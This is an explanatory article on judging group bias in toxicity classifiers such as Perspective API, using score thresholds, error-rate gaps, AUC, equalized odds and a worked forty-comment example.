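# Score thresholds and score distributions in judging whether a toxicity classifier is biased against groups

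## How a toxicity score becomes a decision about a group

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads a comment and returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the comment is more likely to be toxic, which in most of this work means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make someone leave the discussion. To turn scores into decisions, someone running a website or cleaning a dataset has to pick a threshold, and the software flags every comment that scores at or above it.

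Since at least 2017, developers have known that these classifiers tend to give high scores to harmless comments that mention certain groups, such as gay people. There is less agreement on how to measure the problem. A developer can count the wrong decisions at the threshold in use, or ignore thresholds and check whether toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. A developer can also check whether a given score means the same thing for every group, or swap the identity word in a sentence and measure how much the score changes. The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and a developer can improve some of the results just by lowering every score.

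### Perspective API and its training labels

Much of the evidence comes from Perspective API and the datasets released by its maker, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective is a free service that scores comments sent to it by a publisher's software. It launched in February 2017, when THE Journal's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017) listed The New York Times and The Economist among the papers that had already tested it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. The datasets will outlast the service. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most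 used open alternative, was trained on them, and so were at least two of the seven classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026).

Developers build a toxicity classifier by paying people to label comments and then fitting a model to those labels, rather than by writing rules for toxicity. During training, the model scores each comment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference between the score and the label. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled each comment as toxic or non-toxic.

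Perspective came to use graded labels. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party copy of notes from Perspective's documentation, three to ten people rated each comment, and if six out of ten called it toxic, its label was 0.6. A score of 0.8 is therefore usually taken to mean that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic, an interpretation that a GitHub user quotes from the documentation. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this interpretation, partly because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section.

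They also found that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity didn't match the instructions given to raters. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions accepted either. A classifier's "errors" are disagreements with such raters' labels, so any flaw in the labels affects every error rate.

The most important labels for questions about groups come from the Civil Comments data. Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. When it shut down, its operators left the comments in a public archive, and Jigsaw had crowd workers label them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the resulting dataset of 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, 450,000 of which also have labels for the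 identities they mention. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". For the identity labels, they answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a fixed list. This method catches phrases like "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity words would miss.

The 450,000 comments are not a random sample, because Jigsaw used earlier models to select some that were likely to mention an identity. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset, the published toxicity label is the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic. Counting errors therefore requires a threshold for the label as well as the score. For instance, a comment could count as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic.

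### What sites and researchers do with a score

The most direct use of a score is automatic removal. Coral Project's manual *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on that warns writers and rejects any comment whose Perspective score exceeds a set value, 0.8 by default. On the website of Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, Jigsaw's researchers advised against automated moderation because the models make too many errors. They suggested using the models to help human moderators choose what to review.

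Google's *When computers learn to swear* reports that in 2017 New York Times staff were reading about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the newspaper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. With Perspective helping moderators sort the queue, the newspaper tripled the number of articles open to comments, according to Google's *New York Times*. Moderators who work down a queue from the highest score need no threshold. A platform with few moderators might instead publish everything scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest, as in an example from the ModsysML notes. Forum software from Discourse let administrators set one threshold for warning a writer and another for alerting moderators.

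The third use is filtering data, which has grown as developers of language models try to keep abusive text out of training. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Filtering thresholds differ in type as well as value. In *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, the developers score documents with their own classifier and drop the 5% with the highest scores in each language, so the cutoff depends on rank rather than a fixed score. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, applies two thresholds to Detoxify's scores. In its example settings, text below 0.1 passes, text above 0.5 fails, and a language model can review text that scores in between.

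If the ModsysML copy is faithful, Perspective's documentation suggested thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for studying harassment and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering data, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used ad hoc values such as 0.7 and often did not report them. Even a fixed threshold could become stricter or looser over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%.

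Who a biased score harms depends on how the score is used. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores comments containing the word "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic. If a site removes everything above the threshold, people will find it harder to discuss any topic where the word comes up naturally. If the site reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner and everyone else's later. If moderators review comments in groups but publish them in one batch, the bias may harm no author. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias" in a model from unfairness in a particular application of it.

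### How the word "gay" came to raise a score

Early versions of Jigsaw's model gave unreasonably high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In slides from 2019, Jigsaw shows a naively trained model that scores "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82, which is high enough to be rejected at the Coral plugin's default threshold.

The problem came from which comments the dataset contained. According to Google's training material for developers, the Jigsaw team audited the labels and found them correct. In the Wikipedia data, Dixon and colleagues found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall, so a comment containing the word was six times as likely to be toxic as one picked at random. Their held-out test set was 9.6% toxic. If the training data had about the same share, Bayes' rule implies that roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" were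 toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). On this data, a model that raises the score whenever the word appears will make smaller errors than one that ignores it.

More harmless comments containing the same word would correct this tendency. Dixon and colleagues note that the models could use context, but with so few harmless examples, ignoring it added little to the training error. So a shortage of harmless examples was enough to produce the bias, even without prejudiced raters or wrong labels.

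Google says that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The figures fit that claim for "gay" but not for "black", which occurred in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, or "muslim", at 0.2% and 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, very roughly 11% of comments containing "black" and 19% of those containing "muslim" were labelled toxic. Google may be describing different data, because Perspective's models were trained on more comments than Jigsaw made public. Of the 13 terms whose frequencies Dixon and colleagues list, "gay" was the most skewed towards toxic comments, so using it as the example makes the mechanism look clearer than it probably was for most groups.

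### Groups, thresholds and errors

In most of this research, a group is a set of comments that mention an identity, not a set of people who write comments. Dixon and colleagues defined groups this way because information about authors is often unavailable. A homophobic insult and a gay man's account of his weekend can therefore fall into the same group. Some studies concern authors or dialects, in particular African-American English, which Perspective and academic classifiers also flag too often. In those studies, "group" refers to the people who write the comments. Borkan and colleagues call the comments outside the group the background.

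Statisticians say that a model discriminates well when it tells two classes apart, which is a toxicity classifier's job, but in ordinary speech, to discriminate is to treat a group unfairly. Either sense would fit when Dixon and colleagues write that their model is not meant to "discriminate between the gender of the people" in a comment. From here on, *separation* means how well the scores tell toxic comments from harmless ones, and *discrimination* means only the unfair treatment of a group.

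A threshold *t* can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of harmless comments that score *t* or more, divided by the number of all harmless comments.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of toxic comments that score below *t*, divided by the number of all toxic comments.

The error gap is the group's error rate minus the background's error rate at a stated threshold *t*. If the FPR gap is positive, the software flags harmless comments about the group more often than other harmless comments. The gap has to be reported with its threshold, because changing *t* changes the rates and usually the gap.

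The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones without error. Scores unrelated to toxicity would give an AUC of about 0.5.

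### Forty comments

The definitions are easier to hold on to with numbers. Take forty invented comments, ten of each kind, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Comments | Toxicity scores | Flagged at 0.5 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, harmless | .05 .05 .10 .10 .15 .15 .20 .25 .30 .35 | 0 of 10 | FPR 0% |
| Background, toxic | .55 .60 .65 .70 .75 .85 .90 .90 .95 .95 | 10 of 10 | FNR 0% |
| Group, harmless | .20 .25 .35 .40 .45 .55 .60 .65 .70 .75 | 5 of 10 | FPR 50% |
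| Group, toxic | .60 .65 .70 .75 .80 .85 .90 .90 .95 .95 | 10 of 10 | FNR 0% |

The classifier catches every toxic comment in both the group and the background, so the FNR gap is zero. But it flags half of the harmless comments about the group and none of the harmless background comments, so the FPR gap is 50 percentage points. The scores are modeled on what happened with "gay". Harmless comments average 0.49 in the group and 0.17 in the background, while toxic comments average about 0.8 in both.

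Far fewer than half of the comments in real comment sections are toxic; in the Civil Comments data, 8% are. The error rates and AUC don't depend on the ratio of toxic to harmless comments. But the share of toxic comments in each group does affect how likely a comment with a given score is to be toxic.

AUC shows a smaller gap between the group and the background for the same forty comments. The background AUC is 1 because the lowest toxic score (.55) is above the highest harmless score (.35). The group's ten toxic and ten harmless comments make 100 pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in 90 pairs, the two tie in 4, and the harmless comment scores higher in 6. Counting each tie as half, the group's AUC is 0.92.

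## What changes when a model lowers every score

In the forty-comment example, the FPR gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 50 points. Suppose the classifier's developer releases a new version and announces that the gap has shrunk. Quite different changes to the scores could lie behind the announcement, for instance:

- Uniform lowering: the new version multiplies every score by 0.625, so a comment that used to score 0.80 now scores 0.50.
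- Group shift: the new version subtracts 0.20 from the score of every comment about the group and leaves the background alone.
- Better separation: the new version gives the group's harmless comments scores of .05 .10 .15 .15 .20 .25 .30 .35 .40 .55, and every other score stays as it was.

The table compares them at a threshold of 0.5. In the last two rows, a tie counts as half.

| | Original scores | Uniform lowering | Group shift | Better separation |
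|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, group | 50% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| FPR, background | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FPR gap | 50 points | 0 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| FNR, group | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| FNR, background | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions out of 40 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean score, harmless group comments | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a toxic background comment outscores a harmless group comment | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
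| Chance that a toxic group comment outscores a harmless group comment | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Uniform lowering is the only one of these changes that increases the number of wrong decisions, from 5 to 9, yet it does best on the FPR gap, which disappears. The software now flags only comments that used to score 0.80 or more, so it stops flagging harmless comments about the group. But it also misses nearly half of all toxic comments, including 40% of those about the group and 50% of those in the background. Checking the FNR gap as well would not cause much alarm, because the gap is only 10 points and the software catches a larger share of the toxic comments about the group.

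If the site then lowers its threshold to 0.3125 (0.5 × 0.625), it makes exactly the same decisions as it did originally, and the 50-point gap returns. Lowering every score can also widen the gap. At a threshold of 0.25, the FPR gap is 60 points with the original scores and 70 points with the lowered ones.

With the group shift, the filter no longer catches three harmless comments and two toxic ones, all about the group. A site could get the same result from the original scores by using a threshold of 0.70 for comments about the group and 0.50 for everything else. The shift may be worthwhile, since it reduces total errors by one, but some of the toxic comments it lets through could be attacks on the people it was meant to help.

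Developers sometimes offer the simpler evidence that harmless sentences about the group now get lower scores. The mean score of the group's harmless comments falls under all three changes. Uniform lowering even shrinks the gap between that mean and the background's mean, from 0.32 to 0.20, because multiplying every score by 0.625 multiplies the differences between scores by the same amount. So a lower score for "I am a gay man" is weak evidence of learning unless the developer also shows what happened to the scores of toxic comments.

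### What the order of the comments adds

The order of the scores distinguishes uniform lowering from the group shift and better separation, without a threshold. Matching each of the ten toxic background comments with each of the ten harmless comments about the group gives 100 pairs. With the original scores, the toxic comment scores higher in 85 pairs, ties in 5 and scores lower in 10, which gives an AUC of 0.875 when ties count as half. Uniform lowering doesn't change the order in any pair, so the AUC stays the same. After either the group shift or better separation, the toxic comment scores higher in 99 pairs and ties in one, which raises the AUC to 0.995.

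This comparison therefore reveals uniform lowering, but it doesn't distinguish a model that only lowered the group's scores from one that learned to separate the group's toxic comments from its harmless ones. Distinguishing them requires comparing two comments from the group. Subtracting 0.20 from both scores doesn't change which is higher, so the chance that a toxic group comment outscores a harmless one stays at 0.92. That chance rises, here to 1.00, only if the model separates the two kinds of comment better.

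Pooling all the comments would again hide the difference. Across all 400 pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, AUC is 0.949 for both the original and the lowered scores, 0.979 after the group shift and 0.999 after better separation. The group shift is an improvement in one sense, because it puts the group and the background on a more similar scale. But the model is no better than before at telling a toxic comment about the group from a harmless one, and a developer who looked only at the pooled AUC would miss this.

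A larger shift would cause errors in the other direction. After the subtraction, the lowest toxic comment about the group scores 0.40, just above the highest harmless background comment at 0.35. Subtracting 0.30 instead would put some of the group's toxic comments below harmless background ones. Borkan and colleagues have named measures for each of these comparisons, discussed again in the case for judging scores at every threshold.

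Perspective seems to have something close to a group shift, but between languages rather than identity groups. *Toxic Bias* compares German text with its translations and finds that Perspective gives the German versions significantly higher scores. On average, a moderator would act on four times as many tweets in German as in their English translations. Because the translations keep the content roughly constant, most of the difference presumably comes from the language itself. A separate threshold for German could make the number of flagged tweets similar in both languages, but it would not help determine whether Perspective ranks German comments as accurately as English ones.

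### Why lowering every score is the same as raising the threshold

The result for uniform lowering doesn't depend on 0.625 or on these forty comments. Let *f* be any strictly increasing rule for turning old scores into new ones, meaning that a higher old score always gives a higher new score. Multiplying by 0.625 is such a rule, and so is squaring, which lowers every score between 0 and 1, some much more than others.

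Such a rule can't change the order of the comments. A higher score stays higher by definition, and equal scores stay equal because *f* turns both into the same number. AUC depends only on which comment in each pair scores higher and on ties, so it doesn't change, whichever groups the comments come from.

We still need to show that every threshold on the new scores has an equivalent on the old ones. Let *u* be a threshold on the new scores, and let *t* be the lowest old score among the comments that the software flags at *u*.

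1. Every comment that the software flags at *u* has an old score of at least *t*, because *t* is the lowest of their old scores.
2. Any comment with an old score *s* of at least *t* has a new score *f*(*s*) of at least *f*(*t*). Since *f*(*t*) belongs to a flagged comment, it is at least *u*. So the software flags this comment as well.

The threshold *t* on the old scores therefore flags exactly the same comments as *u* on the new ones. If *u* flags nothing, any *t* above the highest old score works. In the example, *u* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.80. Since the decisions are identical, every group's FPR and FNR stay the same, and so do both error gaps. An old threshold *t* becomes *f*(*t*) on the new scores, which is how 0.5 became 0.3125.

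Lowering every score can help a site that was removing too much, but the site could have got the same result by raising its threshold.

The word "strictly" matters because rounding the lowered scores, or replacing negative ones with zero, can give the same score to comments that used to have different scores, and no threshold can then separate them. In the extreme case, a model that gives every comment a score of 0 has no FPR gap at any threshold above 0, and its AUC is 0.5.

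The proof also leads to a test that needs no labels. Suppose a developer replaces the model but keeps the same threshold. If one comment drops from above the threshold to below it and another rises from below to above, their order has reversed. The change can't have been a uniform lowering, because an order-preserving change can move comments across a fixed threshold in only one direction.

### Criterion and sensitivity

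Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s when they studied how well people detect faint signals. A person who answers "yes, I heard it" more often will catch more real tones but also report more that were never played. Signal detection theory therefore separates the ability to tell a signal from noise (sensitivity) from the readiness to say yes (the criterion).

In the simplest version of the theory, as *Beyond detection rate* sets it out, each trial produces some amount of evidence on a single scale, and the observer answers yes if the evidence exceeds the criterion. A yes is a hit if the signal was there and a false alarm if it wasn't. For a toxicity classifier, the evidence is the score and the criterion is the threshold. The hit rate *H* is the share of toxic comments that the software flags, or 1 − FNR, and the false alarm rate *F* is the FPR. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates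 explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the standard formulas:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A positive *c* means the observer leans towards saying no.

In experiments with people, the criterion can change without a detectable change in *d′*. *Research on re-searching* reports a visual search experiment with three conditions. In one condition, participants found more of the targets but also made more false alarms, so the extra hits alone don't show that they searched better. The criterion differed clearly between the conditions (*p* < 0.001), while the differences in *d′* could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.81).

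The figures below come from applying the formulas to the group's twenty comments, with a common correction for rates of 0% and 100% that adds half a comment to each count and one to each total. Uniform lowering moves *c* from −0.85 to 0.73, a large change from a tendency to flag comments to a tendency not to flag them, while *d′* goes from 1.69 to 1.92. The group shift puts *c* at 0 and *d′* at 1.50. Better separation raises *d′* to 2.79.

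In theory, lowering every score uniformly shouldn't have changed *d′*. It did because the formula assumes that toxic and harmless scores follow normal curves of equal width, which these scores don't, and because the correction has a large effect with only ten comments of each kind. AUC doesn't need that assumption, so it is the safer way to compare two versions of a classifier.

The word "criterion" can mislead because it suggests that the observer made a decision. If every light looks a little dimmer to someone, they will produce the same hits and false alarms as someone who has become more reluctant to say yes. Likewise, a list of flagged comments can't show whether a developer lowered the scores or a site raised its threshold.

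### When Perspective's scores fell

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to language models to see whether the models continue them with toxic text. The dataset's makers scored all the text with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues rescored it in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

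Pozzobon and colleagues counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5. By that rule, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% fall, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts work out to 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The mean score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

The size of the drop depends on the threshold. The dataset's makers had picked 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the score range. After the rescoring, the number at or above 0.25 fell by 32%, the number at or above 0.5 fell by half, and the number at or above 0.75 fell by 79%, from 25,000 to 5,228. Jigsaw has said that most Perspective users set their thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, according to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. A site that kept the same threshold could therefore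 have ended up with a much more lenient filter.

The drop was probably smaller on ordinary comments. Most text on the web is harmless, so a collection in which a quarter of the sentences score above 0.75 will include unusually many that the old version overrated. A new version would probably give those sentences lower scores even if its average score over the whole web were unchanged.

The scores did not fall uniformly, since 232 prompts crossed the threshold upwards. The largest individual changes that Pozzobon and colleagues list also went in both directions. A prompt about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while one that called its subjects "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78, reversing their order. But the 232 are only about 2% of the prompts that crossed, and counting crossings does not measure reordering among prompts that stayed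 above or below 0.5. The change could have been mostly a lowering with some corrections, or a thorough reordering that also lowered the average.

The rescoring can't show whether separation improved, because it used no human labels, and "toxic" here means only that Perspective gave a high score. The listed examples look like improvements. Besides the football club, the old version had given high scores to prompts about arthropods and internet-connected devices, and most of the prompts whose scores rose sharply contain swearwords, often run together with other words. But these are the twenty most extreme cases out of more than 10,000 that crossed the threshold.

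Many of the prompts that changed from toxic to non-toxic contain the words "black", "white" or "sex". The newer version may have stopped scoring harmless mentions of Black people as toxic, but it may just as well have begun to miss racist insults. Some of the prompts may just be about colours. Human labels for a few hundred of these prompts would make it much clearer which explanations are right.

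Jigsaw did measure separation, though possibly for a different update. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) tested the existing model and its planned successor on human-labelled comments from Perspective's live traffic. On English, the old model had an AUC of 0.974 and the new one 0.977. Jigsaw launched the successor in December 2021 for ten new languages only, leaving English on the old model and planning to move the other languages later. The dates allow for English having moved by February 2023 but don't establish it. If it had, scores on RealToxicityPrompts fell by a third while separation on ordinary traffic hardly changed.

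### Old thresholds on new scores

When a classifier starts giving lower scores, the systems researchers evaluate with it can also seem to improve. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, ranked 37 models partly by how often Perspective scored their output as toxic. It had added the models at different times and kept their original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored output in April 2023, 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

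They found the same effect with UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic. Its main toxicity measure, the average across prompts of the worst score among 25 continuations, fell from the published 33.2% to 23.6% when the same text was rescored. A team that compared its new method's fresh scores with a rival's old ones could have mistaken a difference of that size for an improvement made by its method.

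With Perspective about to close, many sites face a larger change in scores than any update caused. Moderation API's *Perspective API alternative*, a page from a company that sells a replacement, tells customers to reuse their existing thresholds because both services return scores from 0 to 1. The company also offers to check its scores against a customer's past data, which matters more than the shared range because the same score can mean different things on the two services. If a new service ordered comments exactly as Perspective does but returned 0.625 times the score, its highest possible score would be 0.625, and a site using the default threshold of 0.8 in Coral Project's plugin would never reject anything.

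A site can avoid this by running old comments through both services and choosing the new threshold that flags the same share of them. For people without stored scores, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Matching the share of flagged comments restores the volume of removals, but the new service will almost certainly rank comments differently, so the site will remove different comments and will have to measure its error gaps again.

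## The case for judging the decisions at the threshold in use

Commenters rarely see a toxicity score. They see whether the site published their comment, and readers see the abuse that the filter missed. If a site removes every comment that scores 0.8 or more, it removes a harmless comment at 0.82 but publishes one at 0.75, just as it publishes one at 0.05. How the model orders comments below 0.8 makes no difference to anyone on that site. So the natural evidence for whether a classifier hurts some groups more than others is the mistakes it makes at the site's own threshold.

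Flagging harmless messages and missing abuse both do harm. If a model often marks certain kinds of harmless message as toxic, "those voices will be silenced", as TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* (2019) puts it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, also describes what happens when a filter misses abuse aimed at a group. The group's members have less protection than other users, and some leave the platform.

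Moving the threshold reduces one harm but increases the other. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, among other steps, and says it halved its mistakes in the United States. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), its changes to reduce mistakes also led to more violent and graphic content on Facebook.

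*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers at Google applied this view to a working classifier that penalises content for breaking a product's rules. They considered calibration, or whether a score means the same thing in every group, but decided that it "does not reflect the experience of users". Instead, they compared false positive rates at the threshold in use and found that the rate for one group of users was 5.3 times that of everyone else.

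### Equalized odds and equality of opportunity

The standard definitions come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let *Y* be 1 if a comment is toxic and 0 if it is harmless, let *Ŷ* be 1 if the software flags it, and let *A* be 1 for the group and 0 for the background. The decisions satisfy equalized odds if

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*) for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

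For *y* = 0, this means that the FPRs are equal. For *y* = 1, it means that the software catches the same share of toxic comments in both, so the FNRs are equal too. Both error gaps are then zero.

Equality of opportunity is weaker because it applies only to cases that deserve the good outcome. In Hardt and colleagues' loan example, people who would repay should be equally likely to get a loan whatever their group. In moderation, the good outcome is staying online and harmless comments deserve it, so equality of opportunity means equal false positive rates across groups.

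Neither definition requires a site to flag the same share of comments in each group. Hardt and colleagues reject that rule because a perfect classifier would fail it whenever the groups' base rates differ.

A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its hit rate (1 − FNR) against its FPR at every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under the curve. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve. Equalized odds holds when every group is at the same point and so has the same error rates. A single threshold usually puts groups at different points, so Hardt and colleagues let each group have its own threshold.

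In the forty-comment example, a single threshold of 0.5 left an FPR gap of 50 points, but separate thresholds can satisfy equalized odds. Thresholds of 0.80 for the group and 0.75 for the background give both an FPR of 0% and a hit rate of 60%. Thresholds of 0.60 and 0.20 give both an FPR of 40% and a hit rate of 100%.

A site might prefer a compromise, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 20% for both the group and the background. A threshold of 0.70 achieves this for the group, but no single threshold does for the background, whose curve runs well above that point. Hardt and colleagues handle such cases by adding randomization. For each background comment, the software picks a threshold of 0.20 or 0.75 at random, with equal probability. It therefore always flags comments that score 0.75 or more, never flags those below 0.20, and flags those in between half the time. On average, this catches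 eight of the ten toxic background comments and flags two of the ten harmless ones.

By design, the coin toss makes the software worse at judging background comments. All three solutions produce eight wrong decisions out of forty, compared with five at a single threshold of 0.5. Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds forces a classifier to perform as poorly for everyone as it does for the group it handles worst. They argue that this shifts the burden of poor classification from the people misjudged to the company, which, unlike them, can pay for a better model.

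"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimates how much profit a hypothetical lender would lose under different fairness rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. The lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with one threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equality of opportunity, and 80.2% with equalized odds.

Equality of opportunity also requires fewer wrong decisions on the forty comments. Thresholds of 0.80 for the group and 0.50 for the background give both an FPR of zero with only four wrong decisions. But all four are toxic comments about the group that the filter now misses, so the FNR gap is 40 points.

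Using group thresholds also requires identifying the group at the time of the decision. Beutel and colleagues ruled them out because few users had shared their demographics. A toxicity filter could look for identity words in the comment, but critics object that this holds comments to unequal standards. When Surana (2026) tried group thresholds on Civil Comments in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, they barely narrowed the gaps.

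### The equality differences and the Wikipedia experiment

Dixon and colleagues turned equalized odds into a measure that covers many identity terms at once. For each term *t* in a list *T*, they compute the error rates on the test sentences containing that term and compare them with the rates on the whole test set:

- false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|, summed over all *t* in *T*
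- false negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR*ₜ*|, summed over all *t* in *T*

Both sums are zero under equalized odds. Because the sums use absolute values, a term that the model flags too often adds as much as one it flags too rarely. The sums also grow with the number of terms, so they are mainly useful for comparing models on the same list of terms.

Dixon and colleagues used them to test a remedy for the shortage of harmless comments containing words like "gay". Their baseline was a neural network trained on the 127,820 Wikipedia comments. For the mitigated model, they added 4,620 harmless texts containing the terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments. They took these texts from Wikipedia articles, which they presumed were harmless. Of 1,000 that were checked, 99.5% were. Since toxic comments tend to be short, they balanced toxic and harmless examples separately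 for each range of lengths.

More training data of any kind might have helped, so they also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen texts from Wikipedia articles. They trained each of the three models ten times because results vary between runs.

Dixon and colleagues built a test set of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". Every term appears in the same sentences, so a difference between terms can't come from people writing different things about different groups. To turn scores into decisions, they set each model's threshold where its FPR and FNR were equal on 31,866 ordinary Wikipedia comments.

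| Sum of differences | Baseline | Random control | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The targeted texts reduced the false positive sum by 29%, while the random ones did not help. The false negative sum fell by 16%, even though all the added texts were harmless.

The sums are too large to come from a single model, because each term can add at most 1 and there were only about 50 terms. They presumably pool the ten training runs. In that case, a typical term's FPR was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate in the baseline and about 11 points in the mitigated model. For the FNR, the distance fell from about 7 points to 6. The mitigation therefore reduced the variation but left most of it in place.

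The mitigated model doesn't seem to have reduced these sums by becoming equally bad for every term. Mean AUC on the ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 for the baseline and 0.959 for the mitigated model), and on the template sentences it rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Pinned AUC, a threshold-free measure that Dixon and colleagues introduced alongside the sums, also improved.

### Why each model needs its own threshold

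If Dixon and colleagues had used 0.5 for every model, a mitigated model could have looked fairer just because it gave lower scores. Among the forty comments, the equal error rate threshold is 0.65, where the software flags three of the twenty harmless comments and misses three of the twenty toxic ones. The FPR gap there is 30 points. Multiplying every score by 0.625 lowers that threshold to about 0.41 and leaves the gap at 30 points, whereas at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the gap disappears. Any other change to the scores that keeps the comments in the same order would also leave the gap at 30 points, because the equal error rate threshold moves with the scores.

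Resetting the threshold doesn't expose a group shift in the same way. When the developer subtracts 0.20 from the group's scores, the equal error rate threshold becomes 0.50 and the FPR gap falls from 30 points to 20, but the FNR gap grows from 10 points to 20. Before the change, the software missed 10% of the toxic comments about the group and 20% of those in the background. Now it misses 20% of the toxic comments about the group and none of those in the background.

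Few sites would use the equal error rate threshold in practice. Suppose both error rates are 10% and, as in the ordinary Wikipedia comments, 9.6% of comments are toxic. Out of 1,000 comments, the software would flag about 86 toxic ones and 90 harmless ones. A site that removes comments automatically would want a much higher threshold. Its developers can still compare two versions of the software fairly by setting each version's threshold so that it flags the same share of all comments, say 5%. But if the site plans to install the new version and keep the threshold at 0.8, its users will experience the error rates at 0.8, so the developers should measure those too.

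### Audits that contain only harmless text

Some audits avoid labelling comments by collecting text that is almost certainly harmless and counting how much of it a classifier flags. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) used tweets by members of the US House of Representatives, assuming that politicians would not post toxic content. Of 84,502 tweets, 1,984 mentioned an identity. Perspective flagged 10.3% of these as toxic, while the researchers' own small neural network, trained on Civil Comments with extra examples to balance the data, flagged 6.9%. They concluded that their network had outperformed Perspective at reducing identity-driven bias.

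Both models wrongly flagged some tweets. Perspective flagged 145 tweets that the authors' model passed, including one commemorating victims of the Holocaust, and the authors suggest that it mistook grim subjects for toxicity. Their model flagged 78 that Perspective passed, including good wishes for Ramadan.

The percentages are much weaker evidence. The test contained no toxic tweets, so nobody can tell whether the model with fewer false positives was better or just flagged less overall. Perspective could have got below 6.9% with a higher threshold, and a program that flags nothing would have scored 0%. The test also left out tweets that mention no identity, so it gives an FPR for the group but no background rate to compare it with.

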